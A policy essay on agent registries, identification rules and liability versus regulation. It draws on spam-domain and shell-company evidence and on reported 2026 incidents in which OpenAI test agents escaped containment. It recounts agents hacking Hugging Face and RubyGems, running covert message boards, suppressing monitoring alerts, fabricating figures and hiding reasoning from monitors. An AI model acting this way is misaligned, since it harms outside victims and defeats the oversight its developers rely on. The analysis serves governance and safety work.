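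The policy looked like a success from China's side. CENTR's *Evolution of .CN Registrations* describes a sharp fall in the share of .cn addresses used for abuse, which helped the domain earn trust. That can be true even though people received as much spam as before. Figures from a registry for agents could mislead in the same way. Suppose people make 1,000 complaints a month about agents before the registry opens, and afterwards make 200 about registered agents and 750 about unregistered ones. Someone who saw only the registry's own figures might think it had removed most of the problem, when total complaints had fallen by 5%.

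The .cn case doesn't isolate the effect of identification, because the lowest price of an address rose to 69 yuan (about $10) at the same time. A security researcher told Krebs on Security (2010) that one person would typically register hundreds or thousands of spam addresses a day under .cn. The price of 1,000 addresses rose from at most $150 to about $10,000, and that increase could have driven spammers out even without identification.

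Russia's later experience suggests that price mattered a good deal. From 1 April 2010, anyone registering a .ru address had to supply a copy of a passport or company registration papers, and Krebs on Security expected the spammers to move again. But eWeek's *Russian Spam Domains Increase After China Tightens Domain Registration Rules* reported that .ru addresses still made up a third of the different addresses that one security company saw in spam that August. The requirement had evidently not driven the spammers out, perhaps because sellers didn't check the papers or because spammers used forged or borrowed ones, much as a fraudster might register an agent through a straw principal.

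Liu and colleagues also studied eNom, one of the largest sellers of web addresses. In September 2010 eNom agreed to work with LegitScript, a company that checks online pharmacies, to find customers who were selling drugs illegally. The researchers had a list of 1,223 eNom addresses that spam had advertised for pharmacies, and eNom suspended 825 of them, or 67%. The owners moved 151 to other sellers, 190 stayed active, and 57 disappeared from the .com listings.

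These suspensions hurt spammers more than the Chinese rule did, because that rule had let them keep using the .cn addresses they already owned. But eNom had sold only 9% of the 14,286 pharmacy addresses in the study, so most of the trade continued elsewhere. The suspensions also came late. Spam had advertised these addresses in September and October, and eNom suspended most of them on 22 December, at least seven weeks later. An earlier study of one spam network had found that its addresses lasted less than six days on average. Spammers had probably finished using many of the addresses before eNom suspended them, and revoking an agent's credential after the agent has finished its task would achieve just as little.

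### Firms that sell shell companies

A rule that requires identification also depends on the people who are supposed to ask for it. A shell company has no real business, but it can own property and hold a bank account. If nobody recorded who owns it, police who trace a payment to the company can't trace it any further. Standards from the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering, therefore require governments to be able to find the real owner of every company.

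Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, tested whether the firms that set up companies follow these standards. Posing as consultants who wanted a confidential company, they emailed 1,639 such firms in 176 countries in 2011 and 2012. They received 1,210 replies to 2,280 emails:

- 399 replies demanded a certified copy of a photo identity document, as the standards require.
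- 378 asked for photo identification but accepted an uncertified copy.
- 203 asked for no photo identification at all.
- 230 refused to do business.

Forty-eight percent of the firms' replies fell short of the standards. The researchers stopped before buying anything, but one of them had earlier followed 45 firms through to the final step, and none changed its requirements along the way. The emails therefore probably show what a real customer would have received.

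The researchers also varied the wording of the emails at random. Of the emails that contained only the basic request, 19.5% led to a demand for certified identification. The figure was 16.8% when the email also mentioned the international standards, 16.4% when it added that violations might bring legal penalties, and 16.0% when it instead added an appeal to the firm's wish to do the right thing. None of these differences was statistically significant.

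In tax havens, full compliance was significantly lower when penalties were mentioned, at 23.6% compared with 39.8%. *Global Shell Games*, a book on these experiments, concludes that threatening penalties can backfire. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because the share of tax-haven firms that offered a company with no photo identification barely changed (4.0% and 3.8%), while the share that didn't reply rose from 35% to 45%. Some careful firms probably ignored a customer who seemed suspicious, which prevents the creation of an anonymous company as effectively as asking for a passport.

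The threat also came from a customer and didn't make punishment more likely. *Causes of Noncompliance with International Law* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2015) reports a related experiment in which mentioning international law again had no significant effect, but mentioning the US tax authority reduced offers of anonymous companies. One plausible reason is that firms knew the tax authority could act against them. Many had probably never thought about the international standards, since about 70% of firms in a follow-up survey by Allred and colleagues didn't know they existed.

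Firms in tax havens still did better than the rest. Among those that replied, 35.5% fell short of full compliance, compared with 51.2% in the rich countries of the OECD and 55.6% in developing countries. Allred and colleagues had expected this, because tax havens get much of their income from setting up companies and would suffer badly if the Task Force put them on its blacklist. The comparison can't prove this explanation, since tax havens differ from other countries in many ways.

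A decade of new rules brought no apparent improvement. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compared emails sent to firms around 2010 with a second round in 2020 and 2021. The share that led to an offer with no identification went from 8.7% to 10%, so a customer would have had to try about 11 firms to get such an offer in the first round and 10 in the second. The paper is preliminary and the lists of firms differed, so the small increase may mean nothing.

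The main reform in those years was the public register of company owners, which Britain and the European Union promoted. Owners had to declare themselves but did not have to provide proof. Findley and colleagues found obviously false entries in the British register, including a Mr Jesus Christ who lived in "Heaven". A registry of agents that let operators enter any name would have the same weakness, even if each agent signed its messages securely.

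An agent would also find a careless registrar more easily than a person would. If each registrar has a one-in-ten chance of skipping the check, independently of the others, 20 enquiries have an 88% chance of finding at least one that does (1 − 0.9²⁰). Writing 20 emails might take a person an afternoon, but an agent can send them in seconds and sort the replies.

Banks did little better than formation firms. In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) asked banks around the world to open accounts for shell companies, some of which showed signs of corruption or terrorist financing. The banks treated risky and harmless companies almost alike. The amount of money the customer offered also made little difference, which suggests that the banks were following a routine rather than weighing risk against profit. Software that checks AI agents' credentials would follow its routine every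 time, but it would also keep missing the same things, and attackers could learn what those were.

### Whether the agent itself responds

The commenters, spammers and formation firms were all people or organisations that could worry about what might happen to them. For a language model, the next action depends on its weights, which are the numbers set in training, and on its context, which is the text it has received so far:

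*a* ~ *P*(*a* | weights, context)

A fine that the operator pays does not by itself change either of these, so most of its deterrent effect has to come through the operator.

Researchers could still test whether agents respond to penalties, but they would need to separate the effect of reading about a penalty from the effect of receiving one. Suppose two agents each run a company in a simulated market where production costs nothing. In each round they choose how much to produce, and the price is 120 minus their total output. If they compete, each makes 40 units, the price is 40 and each earns 1,600. If they secretly agree to make only 30 units each, the price rises to 60 and each earns 1,800.

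Now add a rule against such agreements, a 10% chance of being caught in each round, and a fine of 3,000 for each company. An agreement gains a company 200 a round and costs it an expected 300, so an agent that cared only about its company's money would compete. Four groups of agents would show what they respond to:

| | The simulation collects no fine | The simulation collects the fine |
|---|---|---|
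| The prompt doesn't mention a fine | Shows how often agents collude anyway | Shows whether agents learn from losing money |
| The prompt mentions a fine | Shows the effect of the words alone | Shows the effect of words and losses together |

If agents stopped colluding as soon as the prompt mentioned a fine, even when nobody collected it, they would be responding to the prompt's wording. That could be useful and easy to do, but the effect would disappear if the operator deleted the sentence, and an attacker might cancel it by adding other instructions to the context. Researchers could test traceability similarly, by telling some agents that a registry links their actions to their owner, but actually giving the owner's name to the other side in only half the cases.

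If agents kept colluding after reading about the fine but stopped once they started losing money, they would be responding to a consequence. They would still learn of the loss through text, such as a bank balance, but the loss would also leave the company with less to spend, whether or not the agents paid attention to it.

A test of whether a ban deters collusion would also have to measure how the agent behaves after the ban ends. If the market excluded a colluding agent for five rounds, there would be less collusion in those rounds simply because the agent couldn't take part. An agent that returned in a new session, with no record of the ban in its context, would probably behave as it had before.

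Penalties applied during training do change a model, though not always as intended. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor that reasoning for signs of trouble. Bengio and colleagues report that when developers give a model feedback based on this monitoring, the model may learn to hide suspicious steps while still producing the output they were trying to prevent. The monitoring would then show an improvement that hadn't happened.

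Agents can also react to an obstacle by looking for a way around it. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, models turned to more powerful tools after a weaker one had failed. A failed tool isn't a punishment, and the models may only have been trying to finish the job. But an agent whose credential is refused might similarly look for a service that doesn't require one.

The proposal to make agents themselves answerable depends on agents obeying the law to avoid penalties, and this evidence doesn't establish that they do. Until there is better evidence, it is safer to design registries assuming that they influence operators but not the agents' own behaviour.

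### When an operator would take more care

Operators are more likely to change their conduct if the registry checks who they are, they know about the rule, and they believe it will be enforced. China's design, which includes a face check, verifies identity much more thoroughly than Britain's register of company owners did. The other two conditions are harder to judge. Large AI developers almost certainly know that their agents could get them into trouble, but a small shop that has just connected an agent to its bank account may know as little about its duties as most of the formation firms knew about theirs.

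For traceability to change conduct, the operator must also have something to lose. Tax havens had an industry to protect, while spammers with throwaway addresses did not. Liu and colleagues suspect that spammers rescued only the addresses in which they had invested, for instance by getting them into search results. The wholesaler that sent the wrong invoices has customers, a bank account and a reputation to lose, but it is already easy to trace. A fraudster is hard to trace and loses very little when a service blocks one of his agents.

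Registries probably change conduct most among operators that fall between these two, established businesses whose agents act without showing a name. A travel company might let its agent hold 40 hotel rooms under invented names while it looks for customers, because no hotel can tell who is responsible. If the hotels could find out, the company would risk losing its contracts with them, which are worth far more than one weekend's rooms. It could fix the problem the same day by changing the agent's instructions.

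Even this company would behave differently only if it couldn't easily avoid the rule. If just one booking site demanded identification, the agent could use another. The company could also easily switch models. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, less than a year behind the leading closed ones. An identification rule that applied only to the large AI companies would therefore leave operators with a good alternative.

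Doing without a bank account, a telephone line or the largest marketplaces is much harder. Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about spam, finding that a higher minimum price for addresses would probably slow spammers down if it applied everywhere, but not if it applied in only one country. For agents, this favours checking identity at services that most operators need, and having competing services adopt the check together. That might be realistic for banks, which already have to identify their customers, though the experiment with shell companies is a reason to test whether they comply.

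The registry would also have to prevent operators from stockpiling identities. Spammers kept using their old .cn addresses for six weeks after the rules changed. An operator who had registered 500 agents in advance could lose one a day and keep operating for more than a year, unless the registry could block them all at once, as the shared reference number in the Chinese system allows.

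## What tracing and containment did in the incidents of 2026

Legal exposure was not enough to make OpenAI contain its agents. Between May and July 2026, they got into other organisations' systems while the company was training or testing them. This happened even though OpenAI is much easier to find than a spammer with throwaway web addresses and has far more to lose from a lawsuit. The company was also bound by an agreement with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who helped clear its restructuring in 2025. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

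### Three warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately in closed test environments, but the containment failed. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

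METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out the same day. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent a total of six days at OpenAI. The Redwood researcher, Greenblatt (2026), writes that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board. The agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that this was pointless because the program didn't run the check they were trying to beat.

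One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then gave the goal as a reason to continue. This shows that an agent can recognise a probable breach of the rules and go ahead anyway. It wasn't a test of deterrence, since there is no sign that anyone had threatened the agents with a penalty.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face:

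| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next | Time before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant this was | About six weeks |
| 27 June | A security alert, which staff traced to the hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop | 14 days |
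| 5 July | Another alert, which revealed that agents had taken over an internal service | Staff took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, but evaluations resumed on 7 July | 6 days |

Monitoring had therefore worked at least twice, but no rule required the evaluation to stop after an alert. If the alert of 27 June had automatically suspended the evaluation until a senior manager approved a restart, the agents would have lost their access two weeks before the attack, unless the manager had approved the restart too quickly. Such a rule would also interrupt harmless tests, but delaying a test does much less harm than a break-in at another company.

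A separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute went better. On 28 July, its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers during tests of OpenAI models. Staff immediately stopped the evaluations and isolated the machines, and they contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it, according to OpenAI. The activity may have gone on for some time before the alert.

OpenAI also writes in its technical report that its product guardrails would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. It had left them off because it can't measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to. But a monitor could let an agent attack the practice target and stop it when it turned to a real company.

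### How the two companies found the match

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. It announced the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew the agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July, an alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Staff began stopping the evaluation but had not yet seen any link to Hugging Face. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in someone else's online account, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with the break-in. Its investigators had also found the same online account and the name of an OpenAI machine.

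According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI discovered that it was responsible by asking for a precaution that the victim had already taken. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

The identification came a week after the attack ended, and it depended on OpenAI contacting Hugging Face, which a criminal who found the same credentials would not have done. Hugging Face had already contained the attack without knowing who was behind it, so tracing did not limit the damage there. Hugging Face did learn from the tracing what had happened and whom to hold responsible.

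An agent registry probably wouldn't have made this much faster. The model that drove the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and its agents had no reason to deal with outsiders. Neither China's voluntary registration nor Estonia's draft code for private individuals would have covered it. A law could require AI companies to register test agents too, but these agents used the credentials of real Hugging Face users, so a log of their logins would have led first to people who had done nothing wrong. An identifier would have helped only if the agents had kept presenting it while breaking in.

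Identifiers might have been more useful inside OpenAI. Many agents shared one credential for an internal service, so staff couldn't tell from it which agent had done what. Separate credentials would have let staff follow one agent's actions and cut it off. Controlling credentials has limits too. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research work in early July, but agents had rebuilt their message board by 8 July. On 20 July OpenAI deleted 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, which suggests that an identity record is weak evidence once an agent can edit the system that keeps it.

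A simpler measure would be for AI companies to publish the names and addresses of the machines they use for testing, along with an emergency telephone number. This might have saved a few days, because Hugging Face had an OpenAI machine name in its records and could have looked it up. It wouldn't help when an agent works only through other people's machines.

### RubyGems: four months without a culprit

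RubyGems distributes code packages for the Ruby programming language. On 11 and 12 May 2026, unknown users uploaded more than 2,000 packages, many of them malicious. RubyGems closed registration to new users on 12 May, reported the next day that the mass uploads had stopped, and removed more than 500 packages. It reopened registration on 16 May. Five more packages from the same source followed in late May, and 83 on 18 June.

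At the time, people investigating the attack assumed humans were behind it, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, i suoi agenti dietro l’attacco a RubyGems di maggio*. They were puzzled that many of the packages collected British local council documents that were already public online.

Three outside researchers, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), published the explanation on 11 September in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. They worked only from the public packages. Hundreds of these had "oai" in their names, fifteen gave "oai" as the author, and a detection program classified the ones the researchers tested as written by AI.

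Names are weak evidence, since anyone can type "oai". Stronger evidence came from similarities to another case. The researchers had recently found agents using DseWiki, a small German site for programmers, as a message board, and OpenAI had confirmed that those agents were its own. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, the RubyGems agents had accessed 49 of the same files and used the same methods to fetch them. Willison (2026) found this similarity the most convincing evidence.

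OpenAI then confirmed the link, saying its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet for "benign tasks" and to retrieve public information. The agents were in a training run at the time, and OpenAI was still reviewing the incident with RubyGems in September, according to La Opinión's *OpenAI suma otro incidente de seguridad tras el ataque de sus agentes* (2026).

"Benign" describes the agents' tasks better than their methods, since they also tried to steal the access keys that programmers use to publish packages. Ruby Central, the non-profit that runs the site, says the attempt failed. The researchers say they can't entirely rule out a theft, according to TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*.

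The label "oai" was there only because the agents chose to type it. Another group of agents could type a competitor's name and put the blame on the wrong company. A signed identifier would have prevented this, but only if the agents had presented one, and they had already got round RubyGems' email check to create accounts in bulk. The site could have required proof that a real person or company was behind each new account. That would probably have slowed the agents down, though they might have moved to another site, as the spammers moved from Chinese to Russian addresses.

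RubyGems stopped most of the uploads by closing registration, without knowing who was responsible. This meant that no new users could join for four days. An hourly limit on the number of packages published by all new accounts combined might have contained the uploads earlier and inconvenienced fewer people.

OpenAI could have prevented the problem more easily by giving the agent read-only web access through a monitored connection. The agent only needed to read public web pages to collect council documents, so this access would have been enough for the task and would have removed a reason to look for another way out. When OpenAI analysed the Hugging Face attack, it found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible. An agent that can't finish a task within its permissions needs an acceptable way to report that, and training has to reward it for doing so.

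Slow tracing also meant a missed chance to protect other victims. If someone had linked the RubyGems packages to OpenAI in May, the company would have received a complaint from an injured outsider about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. It might have ignored this too, but an outside complaint is harder to leave with one internal team.

### Non-public data in Australia

The Australian case is less well documented. California alleges that OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. One of the sites was reportedly a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The models reportedly accessed the data on 18 June, and OpenAI reportedly discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, but these dates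 remain unconfirmed.

If those dates are right, the government learned of the access 12 weeks after it happened, and OpenAI had known for at least the last ten days of that time. A legal duty to notify the victim within, say, three days could have shortened those ten days, but a registry couldn't have, because OpenAI didn't need help to identify its own agent.

A government portal is one of the better places to require agent credentials, because it already has to check who is asking for a person's records. It could refuse any automated request without a valid mandate. But an agent that gets past the access controls never reaches the credential check, so the site also needs a monitor that detects when a visitor opens records it has no right to see. A rule at OpenAI barring test agents from contacting government systems would have blocked the request even if the site's defences failed, provided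 the agents could not get round the rule.

### What OpenAI changed, and what prompted it

OpenAI's first measures had little to do with tracing. It began stopping the evaluation on 19 July because of activity in its own systems, a day before it made the connection with Hugging Face. After that, it blocked the evaluation entirely, cut research systems off from the internet, and by 23 July had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

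By 26 August, it had also delayed its largest class of training runs, those for frontier models, and was using more computing power to monitor what models write in their reasoning. It said it had tightened safeguards because of both the attack and the abilities of its next model, Astra, so it might have introduced some of these safeguards even without the attack.

Monitoring of this kind helps only if the agents can't interfere with it, so the monitor has to run where they have no permission to change anything. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

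It is difficult to say how much fear of the law drove the response. OpenAI's outside lawyers took part from early on, and Bonta says his office was involved "since the start". By late August a coalition of state attorneys general was also demanding answers, as the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* shows. But the main shutdowns came within six days of the alert. An active intruder with administrator access to a company's own systems is reason enough to act that fast, and OpenAI would probably have done so even if nobody could have sued it.

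Publicity seems to have mattered more for disclosure than identifying the responsible party. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack one day after finding the link, when Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in. According to The Next Web, which cites Reuters, OpenAI learned of the activity on DseWiki weeks before outsiders exposed it but did not make it public. OpenAI was the responsible party both times, so identifying it can't explain the difference.

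OpenAI says that Hugging Face was a security incident that affected third parties, while the wiki case was an example of model misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that OpenAI saw no clear industry standard for reporting such behaviour. The wiki case was certainly less serious, but OpenAI's distinction doesn't explain its silence about RubyGems, which had to turn away new users for four days. Willison thinks OpenAI either couldn't find the attack in its own logs or knew about it and chose not to tell RubyGems, and that both would be bad.

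On 16 September, five days after the RubyGems report, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misalignment and described six more cases. In one, a model answering a routine question about a Californian county used an exposed access key without permission, failed to find the figures it needed and made them up, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026).

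Under the framework, researchers report such cases to senior safety staff, who decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. That could fix the problem from May, when one team's observations did not reach the people handling incidents. But OpenAI decides what to publish, so outsiders still can't tell what it leaves out.

Congress has made fewer changes. The Senate hearing on 30 September ended without agreement, and the AI Agent Accountability Act and the AI Kill Switch Act were still bills in November.

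### California's suit

On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, making two claims under state law. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. The second claim is for public nuisance, meaning conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

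California's case relies heavily on the allegation that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The state doesn't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack. A judge or jury may find it hard to call the attack unforeseeable, because staff had found agents in control of an internal service six days earlier.

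California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. It has named two, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and allowed for 100 more. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each company, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a leading AI developer. The total could be much higher if the court counted every misleading statement or every customer who saw one.

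The other remedies California seeks would matter more. It asks the court to make OpenAI return money it gained through unfair competition and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. An injunction would require monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. Legal responsibility would then impose technical constraints, but long after the event. California filed the suit 18 weeks after the attack ended, and by then OpenAI had changed much of its testing.

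Bonta calls the Hugging Face case "only one of 80 known incidents". The figure comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that uploads a file without asking is much less serious than one that breaks into a company.

California knows about these cases because OpenAI reported them, not because a registry led it to them. A company that sees its reports quoted in a lawsuit may report less next time. The usual remedy is to make reporting compulsory and punish concealment more severely than the incident itself. This works only if regulators can discover what a company concealed in some other way, such as through victims' logs, outside researchers or inspectors with access to the company's records.

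OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the published reports, the stronger safeguards and the disclosure framework. Anthropic, Meta and Google have all disclosed similar incidents, in which their models broke into outside systems during tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* These disclosures are a good argument for industry-wide rules but a weaker defence against the claim that OpenAI ignored its own alerts.

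When reporters last covered the suit, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a nuisance.

### Why criminal charges are harder

To convict a person or company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over an agent's actions, prosecutors have to prove that the person or company acted knowingly or intentionally. Similarly, a burglar's employer isn't guilty of burglary unless it took part in the crime in some way that the law recognises.

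There is no sign that OpenAI told its agents to break into Hugging Face, which would have been the easiest case for holding the company responsible. It told them to hack practice targets, which is a different act. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told the Associated Press that even if an agent "intentionally" does something, it will be hard to attribute that to the company.

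Prosecutors could instead argue that OpenAI was reckless. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, thinks the Justice Department has laws it could use against a company that tests agents recklessly, and might want to make an example of one. But the Act's offence of recklessly causing damage still requires intentional access to the computer without authorisation. Being reckless about what the agents might do would not obviously count as intending that access.

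Proving what a company knew is also difficult when the knowledge is spread among its staff. One OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access in May, on-call staff let the evaluation continue in June, and other people handled the incident in July. Perhaps none of them understood the whole danger. US courts have disagreed about whether prosecutors may combine what separate employees knew.

The FBI doesn't appear eager to test these questions. It has not publicly announced an investigation of the 2026 attacks, and its director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create models intending to commit a crime. An executive order tells prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers, but this also describes people who intend the break-in.

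Jack Nelson, the security chief at the software company Ivanti, compares the situation to owning a tiger and leaving its cage unlocked. The owner didn't want the tiger to attack anyone but knew that it could. The comparison fits a claim of negligence or nuisance, neither of which requires an intention to cause harm. To make it a crime under federal hacking law, Congress would probably have to create an offence of failing to contain an AI agent.

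## Which actions need prior limits and which can be left to liability

Liability alone didn't keep OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face. But prior limits take time and money, and an operator that had to approve everything its agent did would gain little from using it. Lawmakers have faced the same choice with factories, medicines and toxic waste, where the state can set safety rules beforehand, let injured people sue afterwards, or do both.

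### Shavell's four factors

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine which approach works better. Each applies to AI agents.

- Knowledge of the risk. If the people who run an activity understand its dangers better than the state does, liability lets them choose their own precautions. A bookkeeping firm knows which of its clients make large payments. It probably doesn't know how often its agent's model obeys instructions hidden in an invoice.
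- Ability to pay. A judgment-proof operator has too little reason to take care, so liability works badly and a rule may be necessary.
- The chance of escaping suit. Liability is also weak if victims can't find out who harmed them or if each victim loses too little to sue.
- Administrative cost. Courts have work to do only when something goes wrong, but a rule applies to everyone all the time. If an agent makes 10,000 purchases a year and a person spends a minute approving each, that takes 167 hours. If five purchases go wrong and each dispute takes ten hours, liability takes 50.

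Shavell thought the law of his time broadly followed this pattern. The state mostly left ordinary accidents to the courts, and regulated activities that seriously endangered health or the environment. For agents, the four factors will often conflict, and they don't provide a formula for resolving those conflicts.

### Why a modest rule can be enough

In a companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, argued that it is generally best to use both. His model resembles the earlier deterrence condition. If *x* is what a firm spends on care and *r*(*x*) is the resulting chance of harm, society wants the firm to minimise

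*x* + *r*(*x*) × *L*

but a firm that faces only liability minimises

*x* + *r*(*x*) × *p* × min(*L*, *A*)

where *L* is the loss, *A* the firm's assets and *p* the chance that it has to pay. The firm therefore spends too little if it may escape a claim or can't pay in full. A regulator has a different problem. It doesn't know each firm's *L*, so it has to set one standard for all of them, which is too strict for some and too lax for others.

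Suppose a shop and a payroll company both let agents make payments. The shop could lose $400,000 of other people's money and the payroll company $3 million. Each has a 5% chance of such a loss each year. A basic check costs $5,000 a year and cuts the chance to 3%, while a full check costs $30,000 a year and cuts it to 1%. The basic check is best for the shop and the full check is best for the payroll company. Each can afford to pay for the harm, but there is only a 50% chance that it will have to.

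| System | Shop: precautions plus expected harm | Payroll company: precautions plus expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $20,000, with no check | $60,000, with the full check | $80,000 |
| A rule that both need the full check | $34,000 | $60,000 | $94,000 |
| Liability and a rule that both need the basic check | $17,000 | $60,000, with the full check by choice | $77,000 |

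With liability alone, the shop skips the basic check because the check would save it only $4,000 in expected payments, while the payroll company chooses the full check. So if liability is in place, the state has to require only the basic check. With a rule alone, the state would do better to require the full check, because the basic one would leave the payroll company's clients too exposed and bring the total to $112,000.

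This works only while liability influences the payroll company. If it had $500,000 in assets, moving from the basic check to the full one would cost it $25,000 and save it only $5,000, so it would do no more than the rule required. The state would then have to require the full check from both companies, unless it could tell them apart. The example also leaves out inspections. If these cost more than $3,000 a year for the two companies, liability alone would be cheaper than the combination.

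### When nobody knows what a court will require

Shavell's argument depends on firms escaping claims or being unable to pay. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found a reason to combine liability with regulation even when every victim sues and every firm can pay. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if a court finds it careless, and the firm may not know in advance how much care the court will expect.

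Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), the working-paper version, sets out the mathematics. A firm keeps adding care until

*c* = *R* × *b* + *f* × *H*

One more step of care costs *c* and reduces the expected harm, *H*, by *b*. It also reduces *R*, the chance that a court will find the firm's care too low, by *f*. More care therefore benefits the firm by making an accident less likely and a lawsuit easier to defend.

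Suppose it would be best for a person to review 20% of the payments that a bookkeeping firm's agent makes. At that level the expected loss is $30,000 a year. Reviewing one more percentage point would cost $2,000 and prevent $2,000 of expected harm.

If the firm thinks the court could require it to review anywhere from 18% to 22% of payments, with every value equally likely, then reviewing 20% leaves it with a 50% chance of losing a case. Reviewing one more percentage point of payments reduces that chance by 25 percentage points. The extra point is worth $1,000 + $7,500 = $8,500 to the firm, far more than it costs, so the firm reviews more payments than it should. If the court could require anywhere from 0% to 40%, the extra point reduces the chance by only 2.5 percentage points and is worth $1,000 + $750 = $1,750, so the firm reviews too few.

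Now suppose the state requires every firm to review at least 5%. If the firm concludes that a court will require something between 5% and 40%, reviewing one more percentage point at the 20% level is worth $1,143 + $857 = $2,000, exactly what it costs. The firm therefore reviews 20%, four times the minimum. This illustrates the paper's result that, when negligence law also applies, the minimum should normally be lower than the level of care the state wants.

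The result depends on how firms interpret the minimum. Kolstad and colleagues assume that a firm rules out the possibility of courts applying a standard below the minimum and leaves the relative odds of the higher standards unchanged. A firm that took the minimum as a hint of what courts would accept might review less. In a comment on the article, *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) add that the argument needs a further, mild premise. A minimum also makes matters worse for firms that are already too careful.

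For most AI agents, it is probably very uncertain how much care courts will require. Kolstad and colleagues contrast car accidents, where courts have settled what careful driving means, with genetic engineering, which was new when they wrote. Agents are much closer to genetic engineering, since courts have hardly begun to decide how closely a business must supervise them.

### Four actions

The first action is an agent's purchase of a $35 desk lamp for an office, which has 30 days to return it. The office knows best whether it needs a lamp and can easily pay for one. Nobody would sue over $35, but a refund makes a lawsuit unnecessary. Having staff approve every such purchase would cost more than it saved. The agent could still order 1,000 lamps, so the office needs a monthly cap, but there is no reason for the law to require one.

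A $50,000 transfer is different because a fraudster may withdraw the money within minutes. Suppose 1 in 1,000 such transfers is fraudulent, and a phone call to the recipient costs $15 in staff time and catches nearly every fraud. The call prevents an expected loss of about $50, so it is worth making. At the same fraud rate, it wouldn't be for transfers below about $15,000. An operator that can afford the loss will probably work this out for itself. The bank still has a reason to insist on the call, because some operators can't afford the loss and the bank sees frauds against many customers.

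Suppose an agent at the hospital is about to change how a live system calculates drug pump doses. If the change makes doses ten times too large, patients may die before anyone notices. Doctors might blame some of the deaths on the patients' illnesses, so the families might never sue. The hospital knows its own equipment better than any regulator does, so the state has a reason not to prescribe individual settings. But it can require hospitals to test changes on a copy of the system and have a named person approve them.

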